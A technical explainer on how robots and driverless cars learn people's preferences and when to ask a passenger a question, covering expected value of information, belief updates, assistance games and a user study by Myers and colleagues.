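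Pessimism also depends on detecting where the model is wrong. If every dynamics model in the ensemble makes the same mistake, their predictions match and the penalty is close to zero. Where pessimism does work, it makes the policy more cautious but gives it no new information. A car with no recordings of overtaking would stay behind the slow car, which may be safe but isn't what a hurried passenger wants.

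### Different people, different days

The methods above treat all answers as evidence about one fixed reward function. Suppose half of a fleet's passengers prefer to overtake and half prefer to wait. The Bradley–Terry formula fits their pooled answers best when the two options have equal reward, so even after thousands of comparisons the learned reward favors neither option, just as it would with no information about the passengers. Pooling worked well for the six volunteers in the maze because they were all teaching the same goal.

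A designer can learn a separate reward function for each person, and a shared dynamics model makes this easier. But the same passenger may be in a hurry on Monday, with a flight to catch, and patient on Sunday. The designer can't tell the two days apart from last month's answers unless the recordings include something that differs between them, such as the destination. The designer can train the robot for a range of preferences in advance and have it ask later which one applies.

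Some situations are missing because nobody thought of them. Automatic selection helps a little, since a computer searching a large pool may find a revealing comparison that no engineer would have written, but it can only search what someone recorded or what a model can generate. The person who wanted the ball to avoid one area of its maze could teach this because some recorded paths went through that area. If none had, no clip could have revealed the objection, although a pessimistic policy would probably have avoided the area anyway.

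Pessimism protects against unfamiliar actions, which a policy can avoid, but not against unfamiliar events outside the robot's control, such as a ladder falling off the lorry ahead. The car then has to brake, swerve or drive over the ladder, and if the recordings contain nothing similar, pessimism penalises all three.

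## What to train so that an answer takes effect at once

A passenger's answer can affect a car's next manoeuvre only if the car has already learned to drive for both hurried and patient passengers, because it can't learn how to overtake in the few seconds after the answer. Mid-run querying therefore requires the slow training to happen before deployment, so that during the run the robot only has to update its belief about what the person prefers.

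### Training for many preferences in advance

Myers and colleagues assume that designers can sample task vectors during training. For each sample ω, they train *task-conditioned* Q-values, written Q(s, a; ω), where s is the situation and a is the action.

The driving simulator experiment used networks trained for 587 task vectors. The car received 100 of these networks, and the other 487 were used to simulate passengers, with their Q-values determining the answers to the car's questions. So the car had never trained on any simulated passenger's exact preferences, although all the preferences came from the same distribution. Training ran for 60,000 simulated steps. If that figure is for each network, as seems likely, the car's 100 networks took 6 million steps to train, whereas a passenger's answer changes only 100 probabilities.

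The simulated passengers differ in four features, which make 81 combinations at three levels each. A hundred samples could cover these, but not the 243 combinations that a fifth feature would make. A single network that takes ω as an input avoids separate training for each combination. Myers and colleagues trained a network of this kind for an arm that pushes a block. It takes the goal position as an input, so it gives an estimate for any goal on the table, including goals between the ones it was trained on. Such estimates are more trustworthy when a small change in the goal requires only a small change in the movement.

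The training also needs a reward function for every ω, which can be hard to supply because people often use preference learning when they can't write down a reward. A designer can write one formula for driving, with adjustable settings for speed and lane. But to train a robot to fold a towel, the designer may have to learn a family of reward functions from many people's recorded comparisons, which means running the batch cycle before the robot can ask mid-run.

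### From an answer to an action

The robot starts with a prior, which is its belief before anyone has answered. Myers and colleagues use the true distribution of preferences if they know it, and otherwise give every sampled task vector the same probability. After n answers, the belief is

P(ω | answers) ∝ P(ω) × L₁(ω) × L₂(ω) × … × Lₙ(ω)

where Lⱼ(ω) is the probability, under the response model, that a person with task vector ω would give answer j in the situation where the robot asked. The sign ∝ means that the robot then rescales the results to sum to one. It takes the action a with the highest

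Σ P(ω | answers) × Q(s, a; ω)

summed over all the task vectors in its library.

Suppose the library contains queasy passengers as well as hurried and patient ones. A queasy passenger likes speed but gets carsick from lane changes. The car asks whether to overtake a slow car or slow down, and later whether to go faster on an open road. Each kind of passenger gives the answer that suits them with probability 0.88.

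| | Hurried | Patient | Queasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of answering "slow down" behind the slow car | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Belief after that answer | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Chance of answering "faster" on the open road | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Belief after both answers (rounded) | 11% | 11% | 79% |

Each task vector comes with Q-values for every situation, so these two answers also affect what the car does at the next junction, even though it has asked nothing there. The car needs to ask fewer questions, but it can infer preferences the passenger doesn't have. If every hurried passenger in the library likes driving close to the car in front, a passenger who says "overtake" will get tailgating as well. A designer can prevent this by sampling speed and following distance independently.

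An arm can move in infinitely many directions, so it can't compare the weighted Q-values of every action. Myers and colleagues instead have it average the movements that the trained policies output, weighted by the belief. If the belief gives equal probability to a goal on the left and one on the right, the arm moves straight ahead, towards neither. This can't happen in the driving simulator, because the car always takes one of five actions.

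### A preference outside the library

Suppose the passenger is queasy, but the library doesn't include that type. One of their two answers points to a patient passenger and the other to a hurried one, so the belief returns to 50% each. On a journey with a mixture of questions, the belief will keep swinging, and the passenger will notice that the car asks a lot of questions and never settles into one way of driving.

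In heavy traffic the failure is different. The car asks only about overtaking, and after four answers of "slow down" it puts the odds that the passenger is patient at about 3,000 to 1. When the road clears, the car drives too slowly and is too sure of its estimate to ask whether it should speed up.

A designer can detect the first version by comparing the passenger's answers with the predictions of the best-fitting task vector. If the library covers the passenger, that vector should predict about 18 answers in 20. Only 11 or 12 correct predictions in 20, over a long record, suggests a gap in the library. The heavy-traffic version passes this check because queasy and patient passengers give the same answers about overtaking. The car must also ask some questions on the open road to expose it, even though it is confident of the answers. More questions won't fill the gap, because the update can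 only redistribute probability among the task vectors that the designer supplied.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out that inferring a person's goal is hard when there are many possible goals, or when the candidates are hard to list. They instead train the assistant to increase the person's *empowerment*, their ability to control what happens around them, which requires no list of goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea from a single time step to several, and warns that help based on a slightly wrong reward function can do direct harm. In the car, an assistant trained this way might choose a lane from which the passenger could still either overtake or take the next exit. Empowerment is a reasonable fallback when no task vector fits, but it doesn't identify which option the passenger wants.

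The response model can be wrong even if the library is complete. Most methods treat people's choices as noisy but otherwise correct reports of what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) note in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that this assumption can fail when people are still learning what they want. Someone on their first driverless journey may reject overtaking at the start and welcome it ten minutes later. The update formula gives both answers the same weight, however old the first is.

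### A wrong prior

Giving every sample the same probability is neutral only if the samples reflect the actual passengers. Suppose 90 of the car's 100 task vectors describe patient people and 10 describe hurried ones, while real passengers split evenly. For simplicity, assume that all the patient vectors have the patient Q-values used earlier (1 for overtaking, 3 for slowing down) and all the hurried vectors have the hurried ones (5 for overtaking, 3 for slowing down).

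The car starts with a 10% belief that its passenger is hurried. If the passenger said "overtake", the belief would rise to only 45%, and the average Q-value of overtaking would be 2.8, still below the 3 for slowing down. Neither answer would change what the car does, so a car that asks only when the answer could matter won't ask. Half of its passengers lose 2 points of reward behind every slow car.

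This failure is hard to see in the logs, because a low number of questions looks like good performance. Better signs are complaints and passengers overriding the car when it hadn't asked them anything. If the car did ask, the hurried passenger would have to say "overtake" twice before it obeyed, and would probably conclude that answering made no difference.

### Averages that assume a later answer

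Suppose the motorway splits in ten kilometres. Hurried passengers want the left branch and patient ones want the right. The branch a passenger wants is worth 10 to them, and the other is worth nothing. The car could also turn off now onto a smaller road that avoids the split and is worth 7 to everyone. The Q-value of staying on the motorway is 10 for both kinds of passenger, because a car trained for the hurried passenger would go left and a car trained for the patient one would go right. The average is therefore 10, which is more than 7, so the car stays on the motorway.

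But if the passenger has fallen asleep by the time the car reaches the split, the car has to guess which branch to take, and the motorway is then worth 5. Using the weighted average implicitly assumes that someone will settle the disagreement before the car gets there.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge this error and expect another to partly offset it. When their robot estimates what a question is worth, it assumes that it will ask no more questions on that run, which is too pessimistic. Where the averages are too optimistic, a question will also look very valuable once the robot arrives, so the robot will probably ask it then. They call for theoretical work on how the two errors interact. The argument depends on someone being available to answer at the split. Once the robot is in use, a designer should look for urgent questions at points of no return, and for runs that score well below their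 predicted reward when nobody answers.

### Learning and acting in one process

A robot can avoid the error if it plans its questions and its actions together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at first what that reward is. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*. In the alternative, *reward learning*, the robot first collects feedback and settles on a reward function, and then a policy maximises that function as if it were correct.

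In an assistance game, the robot can act before it has finished learning, so it can postpone a question until the answer matters. Suppose a car might need to know ten things about a passenger, each of which matters on one journey in five. At 20 seconds a question, asking everything before setting off takes 200 seconds. If the car waits until each question becomes relevant, it asks two on average, which takes 40 seconds. The passenger can also see the actual road when answering. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* makes a similar argument about training, observing that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when people are least sure what information would help.

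The robot can also plan around answers it has not yet received. Let q be the chance that the passenger will be awake at the motorway split and answer correctly. The motorway is then worth 10q + 5(1 − q), which exceeds the 7 for the smaller road only if q is above 0.4. If the passenger is already yawning, the car should take the smaller road or ask about the split now. Averaging the Q-values leads to the same choice whatever q is.

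A robot can learn to ask without a separate rule for it. In *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a robot that never observes the reward learns to query the person in simple games because doing so leads to better results.

This requires much more computation. A car with five actions can form ten pairs to ask about. At each step it can ask nothing, or ask about one pair and hear one of two answers, which makes 21 possibilities. It then takes one of its five actions, which brings the total to 105. Over five steps there are about 13 billion sequences, without counting what other drivers might do. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying decision problems as intractable and reports that the few earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible reward settings. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to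 list and solve for one by one.

Like an assistance game, the method of Myers and colleagues can leave a question until it becomes relevant and then act on the answer. To save computation, it considers one question at a time and doesn't plan for later ones, so each step needs only 20 hypothetical updates (ten pairs with two answers each). This compromise seems sensible when passengers nearly always answer, but not when the robot must commit to a course of action long before anyone can answer.

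### Starting from old answers and buying new ones

Recorded comparisons can supply a better prior than an arbitrary set of samples. In *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) start with a broad prior, multiply it by the likelihood of every recorded answer, and use the result as the system's belief when it starts interacting with its user. They test this in a linear bandit, a simplified problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a numerical reward, and its choices don't affect what it faces next.

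Their model of the people who gave the old answers has two parameters: β, from the response model, sets how reliably choices follow the rater's own opinion, and λ sets how close that opinion is to the truth. When the goal is to serve one person, λ can instead represent how closely that person resembles the population that supplied the recordings. An individual's reward weights then differ from the population's by a random amount with standard deviation 1/λ, so the typical difference is 0.1 when λ = 10 and 1 when λ = 1. Unless the robot learns something about its user directly, even a million old comparisons can't reduce its uncertainty about that user below this level. A designer who sets λ too high will therefore get the unresponsive car from the earlier example.

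Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, adds the option of paying for further answers. The algorithm, warmTSOF, repeats these steps:

1. It draws one plausible reward function, based on the old comparisons and everything it has observed since.
2. It finds the two options with the highest reward under that function.
3. If their rewards differ by less than a threshold, it asks the rater which is better and pays a fixed cost for the answer.
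4. It updates its estimate and takes the best option. If it didn't ask, it simply takes the option that was already ahead.
5. It receives a numerical reward, less the cost of any question, and adds the result to its data.

Agnihotri describes the experiments as preliminary. They used 10 options, 20 old comparisons and 300 rounds, with results averaged over 100 repetitions. Agnihotri leaves the formula for the threshold to later analysis. A robot would also need a substitute for the numerical reward, because passengers don't give one after every lane change.

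A more basic weakness of the rule for asking is that it checks whether one imagined passenger is nearly indifferent, while the designer needs to know whether different possible passengers would want different actions. If two options are nearly equal for the user, choosing the wrong one does little harm, and the answer is close to a coin toss. With β = 10 and a difference of 0.01, the user picks the better option only 52.5% of the time. Conversely, suppose the algorithm has to choose between overtaking and slowing down for a passenger who is equally likely to be hurried or patient. Whichever kind it draws in the first step, the two actions differ by 2 points, so with a threshold of 1 it never asks, although an answer would be very useful. Penalizing questions is still useful, because it forces the designer to weigh them against the reward they bring.

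### Where to keep the answer

A robot can store a user's answer in its belief for the current run, in a profile of that user, or in the weights of its policy or reward model after retraining.

| | Takes effect | Affects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief for this run | Immediately | This person, until the run ends | The robot asks the same questions again next time |
| User profile | At the start of the next run | This person on later runs | The preference changes, or someone else is in the car |
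| Weights | After retraining and checks | Everyone who uses the new version | The robot loses behaviour that it had already learned |

A profile can be the final belief from one run, which the robot loads as the prior for the next. But that belief can be so confident that a new answer barely changes it. After three answers of "overtake", the car assigns a 99.8% probability to its passenger being in a hurry. If the passenger says "slow down" the next morning, the probability falls only to 98%, and the car overtakes anyway. To avoid this, a designer can mix the stored belief with the original prior before each run. With 70% of the weight on the stored belief and 30% on an original prior of 50%, the probability starts at 85% that morning. "Slow down" then lowers it to 43%, so the car doesn't overtake. The right mixture depends on how often people's preferences change.

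A shared record may be enough for robots that can't tell their users apart. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) describes a robot in a public place that counts how often each way of speaking succeeds and fails. If both counts start at one, the estimated success rate after eight successes and two failures is 9/12, or 75%. The next visitor benefits at once, without retraining, though the estimate may reflect the tastes of quite different people.

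A robot can also store how a person communicates instead of what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models repeated interactions between the same person and assistant, in which the person's preference can change every round. The assistant sees only the person's action and learns how to respond to it. If a passenger's double tap on the screen meant "hurry" on Sunday, it still means that on Monday, even though the passenger's wishes are different.

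Retraining can add the queasy passenger to the library, which neither a belief nor a profile can do. But an answer helps only if it concerns behaviour that the policy is still learning. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) used *PEBBLE*, the method of Lee and colleagues, to train an agent to cross a square to a goal. The usual ways of choosing questions often picked clips from parts of the square that the current policy rarely visited. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little for the agent's next attempt. Hu and colleagues call this *query-policy misalignment*.

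Hu and colleagues address this by asking only about the most recent attempts, usually the last ten, and drawing half of the policy's training data from the same attempts. When a program supplied the same number of answers to each method, theirs did considerably better than *PEBBLE* on six simulated walking and running tasks, and it also helped on three manipulation tasks. The walking and running results got worse when they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history instead. The result applies only to an agent that keeps learning between questions. Shin and colleagues train the policy only after the last answer, so there is no current policy for the questions to match.

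Mid-run questions avoid most of this problem because they concern the robot's current situation. A designer who saves the answers for retraining gets comparisons from situations that the deployed policy reaches. However, these comparisons won't reveal a better manoeuvre that the robot never considers, and they become less relevant as the policy changes.

Even relevant answers can damage a reward model if there are few of them. *FLoRA* (2025) describes a robot that had already learned to close a drawer. The researchers fine-tuned its reward model on a small number of preferences about the style of the movement. The new model gave high reward only in a narrow region, so a policy trained on it learned to avoid the whole left side of the drawer. The paper calls this *catastrophic reward forgetting*: the reward model overfits to the new preferences and stops being a good guide to the original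 task. The new comparisons contained too little about the left side to preserve what the model had learned, even though the people who answered had no objection to that side.

A policy can forget in the same way, which is worse when the lesson was about safety. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer blocked an agent's catastrophic actions during early training, and the agent received a large penalty for attempting them, but it kept trying. The attempts became less frequent only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which points to forgetting as the cause. They also tracked one catastrophic action in an agent that had mastered the game Pong, and its probability kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that avoids an action stops producing examples of it, so later updates can erase what it learned unless old examples stay in the training data.

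Designers can't yet predict this damage from how similar the new task is to the old one. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists that relationship, which nobody has quantified for reinforcement learning, as an open problem. So a designer who retrains on a passenger's answers has to repeat the old checks as well as test the new preference.

*FLoRA* limits the damage with a low-rank adaptation of the reward model. This technique usually keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small correction that the network adds to them. A layer that connects 256 units to 256 others has 65,536 weights, while a rank-4 correction has 2,048, so a few dozen answers have less scope to distort everything else. The correction is also small enough to store separately for each person. The robot could load it with the rest of that person's profile and remove it when someone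 else gets in. But the policy would still need training on the corrected reward before the passenger noticed any difference.

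## Deciding when a question is worth asking

Once a car has trained Q-values and a belief about its passenger, it can estimate, before asking a question, how much the answer would help. This estimate is the *expected value of information* (EVOI), which is how much better the car expects to do if it hears the answer before acting than if it acts straight away.

### The value of one answer

Suppose again that hurried and patient passengers are equally likely, but that more is at stake than in the earlier examples. Overtaking the slow car is worth 10 to a hurried passenger and 0 to a patient one. Waiting behind it is worth 4 to the hurried passenger and 8 to the patient one. The expected value is therefore 5 for overtaking and 6 for waiting, so the car waits if it doesn't ask.

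If passengers always answered correctly, the car would overtake for the hurried ones and get 10, and wait for the patient ones and get 8. That averages 9, so the EVOI is 3.

Real passengers make mistakes. With β = 0.5 in the response model, a hurried passenger gives the wrong answer 4.7% of the time and a patient one 1.8% of the time. The car works through both possible answers in advance, updating its belief as it would after a real one:

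| | If the answer is "overtake" | If the answer is "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing it | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Belief that the passenger is hurried | 98.1% | 4.6% |
| Average Q-value of overtaking | 9.81 | 0.46 |
| Average Q-value of waiting | 4.07 | 7.82 |

The car would take the better action after each answer, so its expected value is 0.485 × 9.81 + 0.515 × 7.82, or about 8.79, and the EVOI is 2.79. The possibility of a wrong answer lowers the EVOI by 0.21.

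For any two actions a₁ and a₂, the calculation is

EVOI(a₁, a₂) = P("a₁") × maxₐ E[Q(s, a; ω) | "a₁"] + P("a₂") × maxₐ E[Q(s, a; ω) | "a₂"] − maxₐ E[Q(s, a; ω)]

where P("a₁") is the chance that the person picks a₁, E is the average over the belief, and the vertical bar means "after updating on this answer". The car does this for every pair of actions. If the highest result exceeds the *asking threshold*, c, it asks about that pair.

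If the response model is right, the EVOI can't be negative, because the car could always ignore the answer. It is zero when the same action is best after either answer, however unsure the car is about its passenger.

This also makes the car less likely to repeat a question. If the passenger has just said "overtake", asking again is worth nothing, because overtaking would still be the better choice even if the second answer were "wait". If the passenger has just said "wait", asking again is worth 0.13, because a second answer of "overtake" would make overtaking the better choice by a small margin. Both values are below c = 1, so the car would ask once and then act.

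### Choosing between questions

Now give the car a third option, carrying on at its current speed for the moment, which is worth 5 to hurried passengers and 6.5 to patient ones. The average is 5.75, so without asking, the car still waits. It now has three questions to choose from:

| Question | EVOI with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Overtake or wait? | 2.79 |
| Overtake or carry on? | 2.62 |
| Wait or carry on? | 0.58 |

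If passengers answered perfectly, all three questions would be worth 3, because each separates the two kinds of passenger. The last question is much worse in practice because neither kind of passenger cares much which option they get, so their answers are unreliable. It would also lead to odd exchanges. A passenger who chose "carry on" over "wait" would probably be in a hurry, so the car would overtake, even though that wasn't one of the options.

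A result from research on recommender systems explains why the first question is best. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) studied systems that show a shopper several products and ask which one they like most. They prove that, if answers are error-free, the set of products with the highest EVOI is also the best shortlist, the set from which the shopper could expect to make the most satisfying choice. For noisy answers, they give worst-case guarantees. If a passenger could pick from only two actions, overtaking and waiting would give an average of 9, compared with 8.25 for overtaking and carrying on, and 6.5 for waiting and carrying on.

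Building a shortlist is faster than checking every pair. A car with five actions has only ten pairs, but a shop with 1,000 products has 499,500. To build a shortlist, the computer can pick the best single product and then the best partner for it, which takes about 2,000 evaluations and usually comes close to the best pair.

A robot can also reasonably ask about actions directly instead of asking "Are you in a hurry?" *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* shows that if a system will ask only one question with k possible answers, no other kind of question is better than asking which of k decisions is best. The proof doesn't cover a series of questions.

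### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were using this criterion long before Myers and colleagues applied it to robots. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) credits it to Howard and Matheson (1984) and to Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000). *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) applies it to product ratings, with a rule much like the car's. The system keeps asking the question with the highest EVOI until no question is worth its cost.

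Myers and colleagues cite Viappiani and Boutilier's 2010 paper for EVOI, along with *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011), which applied EVOI to agents that ask a person what to do. According to Myers and colleagues, Cohn's agent could move to any situation and ask for the best action there. A car on a motorway can't go to the next junction to ask about it and then come back. Myers and colleagues' method asks only about the robot's current situation, and it asks the person to choose between two actions, which is easier than naming the best action overall.

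### A misplaced maximum

The formula for EVOI in the preprint of Myers and colleagues' paper differs from the one above. Both there and in the appendix's derivation, the maximum is inside the average, which means finding the best action for each kind of passenger and then averaging the results. But a car has to average first and then choose one action for whoever is on board.

With the maximum inside the expectation, the value before asking is (10 + 8)/2 = 9. The value is 9.96 after "overtake" and 8.09 after "wait", and weighting these by the chance of each answer gives 9 again, so the EVOI as printed is zero. The same is true for every question and every β, because a robot that updates its belief correctly expects its later beliefs to average out to its present one. No question's EVOI would therefore ever exceed a positive threshold.

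Since the robot in the experiments did ask questions, its software can't have computed the printed formula exactly. The paper's prose describes the calculation with the maximum outside the average, as the improvement in the average Q-value of the action the robot actually takes. The 2019 paper on gradient-based optimization defines EVOI this way, as does *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022), which values a question by its effect on the best option's expected utility. This is also the only version that makes sense for deciding whether to ask, because a car that could already choose the right action for each passenger would have no reason to ask.

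The misplaced quantity is still useful. It is what the car would get if it knew its passenger's preferences perfectly, so no question here can be worth more than 9 − 6 = 3. A robot with many possible questions can compute this upper bound first and skip the rest of the calculation if the bound is below c.

### Setting β and c

Myers and colleagues choose β based on the scale of the rewards and how accurately they think people can judge Q-values. They use β = 10 in all their experiments. This value implies that a person picks the better of two actions 62% of the time when their Q-values differ by 0.05, and 95% of the time when they differ by 0.3. When they differ by 1, the person errs about once in 22,000 answers, which seems optimistic for a real passenger glancing at a screen.

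In the overtaking example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the EVOI from 2.79 to 0.70. Below about 0.04, the answers are so unreliable that neither would change what the car does, so the EVOI is zero. If the designer keeps β at 0.5 but assumes, like Christiano and colleagues, that 10% of answers are random, the EVOI is 2.46. If the designer sets β too high, the car asks too often and gives the answers too much weight.

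The threshold c represents the drawbacks of asking. *Active Collaborative Filtering* lists delay, bandwidth and mental effort as examples. One way to set c is to convert these drawbacks into points of reward. If a point of reward is worth ten seconds of the passenger's time, and a question takes twenty seconds, then c = 2 and the overtaking question is worth asking.

Myers and colleagues instead set c by trying different values, in simulation or on data saved during training, until the robot asks about as often as they want. This avoids having to assign a value to a passenger's attention, but the number of questions depends on the simulated passengers and roads. If real traffic presents more difficult choices, the robot will ask more questions with the same c.

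The thresholds were 0.05 for driving and 0.03 for pushing a block. In a simple grid game, the agent asked between five and ten questions per run on all three maps tested once c fell below about 0.0012. A threshold may therefore carry over between similar tasks with the same scale of reward, but a designer shouldn't copy it from a different task. If the designer doubles every reward and halves β, the EVOI doubles, so c has to double as well.

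Using a single c and a single β also leaves out the circumstances in which the person answers. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, by Perrault and Boutilier, lets both the cost of a question and the noise in the answer depend on the current situation. It notes that people often find it easier to answer accurately about conditions they are experiencing or have just experienced. Someone who feels cold can say whether they want the heating on, but may struggle to say what they would want on a mild evening in October. This favours asking during the run. But a passenger on the phone is harder to interrupt than one looking out of the window, so the car should use a higher c during the call.

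### Looking one question ahead

EVOI as defined here is *myopic*, meaning each question's value is calculated as if no other questions would follow. This can lead the car to skip questions that are worth asking.

*Active Collaborative Filtering* warns that two questions can be valuable together even if neither is valuable alone. This was true for the earlier car with a skewed prior, which assigned only a 10% probability to the passenger being in a hurry. One answer of "overtake" wasn't enough to change the car's action, so the EVOI of a single question was zero. Two such answers would have been enough, and being able to ask twice was worth about 0.13. With a threshold of 0.05 per question, asking twice would have been worthwhile, but the car never asked the first question because its EVOI was zero.

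Small losses that keep recurring cause a different problem. Suppose a car loses 0.04 points a second by following the vehicle ahead at a distance that its passenger dislikes. The Q-value of keeping that distance for another second is calculated as if the car will drive exactly as this passenger wants from then on. By this calculation, an answer is worth at most 0.04 points, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the car doesn't ask. It repeats the calculation every second and gets the same result. After ten minutes it has lost 24 points (ignoring any discounting of future reward), and one question at the start could have prevented nearly all of that loss.

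This case also weakens the earlier argument that the method's optimistic and pessimistic errors partly cancel out. That argument is plausible for a motorway split, where the whole disagreement concerns one decision, but it fails if the disagreement is spread over hundreds of small decisions, none of which is worth a question on its own. A designer can handle the simplest cases by multiplying the EVOI by the number of similar decisions still to come.

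The thorough solution is to plan the whole series of questions. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) describes this as the ideal but, like most work in the field, scores questions one at a time. When a robot also has to plan its movements, the number of possible sequences quickly becomes unmanageable, as the assistance-game example showed.

### Asking whenever the robot is uncertain

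A simpler rule is to ask whenever the robot is unsure. Myers and colleagues compare their method with an *uncertainty trigger* of this kind, which they adapted from ThriftyDAgger, a method for requesting human takeovers. The trigger computes the variance, across the robot's belief, of the Q-value of the action that currently looks best. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the robot asks about the two actions with the highest average Q-values.

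The variance measures how much the outcome depends on who the passenger is, which is a different matter from whether the choice of action depends on it. In these three situations, both kinds of passenger are equally likely and answer without errors:

| Overtaking (hurried, patient) | Waiting (hurried, patient) | Best action without asking | Variance of its Q-value | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 4, 8 | Wait | 4 | 3 |
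| 10, 2 | 6, 0 | Overtake | 16 | 0 |
| 10, 0 | 6, 6 | Wait | 0 | 2 |

The second row has the highest variance, although overtaking is better for everyone, so no answer could change what the car does. In the third row, the variance is zero because waiting is worth the same to both passengers, so the car doesn't ask, yet a hurried passenger would gain 4 points if it overtook. No threshold fixes both problems, because one low enough to trigger a question in the first row also triggers a pointless one in the second, and none triggers a question in the third.

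Rules based on entropy, such as the information gain used for choosing between recorded clips, share part of this weakness. They score an answer by how much it narrows down the passenger's preferences, whether or not those preferences affect the next action. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) say in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that EVOI can often find better questions than methods that aim to reduce uncertainty for its own sake. Calibration, for instance by conformal prediction, can make a robot's uncertainty estimate more trustworthy, but the designer still has to check that the uncertainty is about what to do next.

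Uncertainty triggers need no model of how people respond to questions, and they take little computation. They may also be the better choice when the robot is uncertain about the world, such as whether a shape in the road is a plastic bag. A preference question can't resolve that uncertainty, so its expected value of information (EVOI) wouldn't reflect it.

### Tests in simulation

Myers and colleagues compared three ways of asking. The first used EVOI, the second used the uncertainty trigger, and the third asked about the two best-looking actions with a fixed probability at each step.

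In the grid game, an agent had to find its way around walls and lava to a goal square that only the simulated expert knew. The smallest map was 8 squares by 8 and another was 15 by 15. EVOI generally scored higher for the same number of questions. The uncertainty trigger did much worse than asking at random. Myers and colleagues think this is because the agent could reach any goal from almost anywhere, so the Q-values were similar for all goals even when the agent had no idea where to go. As a result, the agent asked questions at moments unrelated to important decisions. Because the trigger follows a fixed rule, the agent could also get stuck in a position where it needed an answer but would never ask, while an agent asking at random would eventually do so.

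In simulated driving, Myers and colleagues tuned the thresholds so that all three methods asked similar numbers of questions. The car using EVOI scored significantly higher than with either other method and asked slightly fewer questions. They then varied c between 0.002 and 1.25, and varied the other methods' settings over narrower ranges, with the trigger's threshold between about 31 and 155 and the probability of a random question between 2.5% and 40%. EVOI kept its advantage, so the result didn't depend on one particular setting.

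A simulated arm pushed a block towards a goal it couldn't see. Because an arm has infinitely many possible movements, the robot computed the EVOI only for a fixed number of random pairs. It asked significantly fewer questions and scored significantly higher than either alternative.

Software with access to the true task vector answered the questions in these tests. The simulated passengers' preferences came from the designer's own formula, which suits the method well, and the results can't show how well it works for people who change their minds or care about something the formula leaves out.

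### The study with 22 people

Myers and colleagues therefore repeated the driving experiment with human volunteers, who answered the car's questions through a web page. Before the drives, each volunteer stated a preferred lane, a preferred speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, and which of the two mattered more. The volunteers then tried the three methods in random order, without knowing which was which, and afterwards rated each from 1 to 7.

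| | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random | EVOI significantly better than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 | Uncertainty |
| Same question at consecutive steps | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 | Both |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.94% | 14.7% | 11.3% | Both |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% | Random |
| "Asked at important points" | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 | Both |
| "Offered reasonable options" | 4.95 | 4.82 | 3.41 | Random |
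| "Questions well timed and picked" | 4.86 | 4.27 | 3.55 | Random |
| "Adapted to my preferences" | 5.32 | 5.05 | 4.23 | Random |
| "Drove the way I wanted" | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 | Random |

EVOI had the best average on every measure. Myers and colleagues put the best average in bold, along with any that don't differ from it significantly at the 5% level. By this marking, 12 of the 18 differences are significant. There is reason to be cautious about one of them, EVOI's lead over random questions in keeping to the preferred lane. The 47% for random questions isn't in bold, so the difference is marked as significant, but the gap of 9 percentage points is small next to the standard errors of 10 and 5 points. If the methods were equally good, we would expect about one of the 18 differences to come out significant by chance.

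The clearest practical gain is in matching the passenger's preferred speed. For a passenger who wants to travel at 25 metres per second, a deviation of 7.94% is about 2 metres per second, compared with 3.7 with the uncertainty trigger and 2.8 with random questions. But the measure uses the average speed over a drive, so a car that alternated evenly between 20 and 30 metres per second would show no deviation. It also includes only the volunteers who cared more about speed than about lanes, so the result comes from fewer than 22 people.

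EVOI led to about a fifth fewer questions than the uncertainty trigger, but the difference from random asking (8.24 versus 8.81 questions) wasn't significant. Its questions were more useful than random ones, though, since the car drove closer to people's wishes after about the same number of interruptions.

The comparison with the uncertainty trigger is harder to interpret because the trigger repeated itself so often. Only about 1.8 of its 10.33 questions differed from the one it had asked a step earlier. A rule against immediate repeats would be easy to add and might remove much of EVOI's advantage. Even with the repeats, the trigger's ratings for adapting to the passenger and offering reasonable options were close to EVOI's. The comparison with random questions is therefore a fairer test of EVOI. But it doesn't show whether the improvement came from better timing or a better choice of options,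 because the random method always asked about the two best-looking actions, while EVOI could pick any pair.

The question counts are more likely to be averages per drive than totals across all five drives. In the simulated driving test, the random method asked with a probability of 20% at each step. If the study used the same setting, 8.81 questions correspond to about 44 steps, which would be only about nine steps per drive if the count covered all five.

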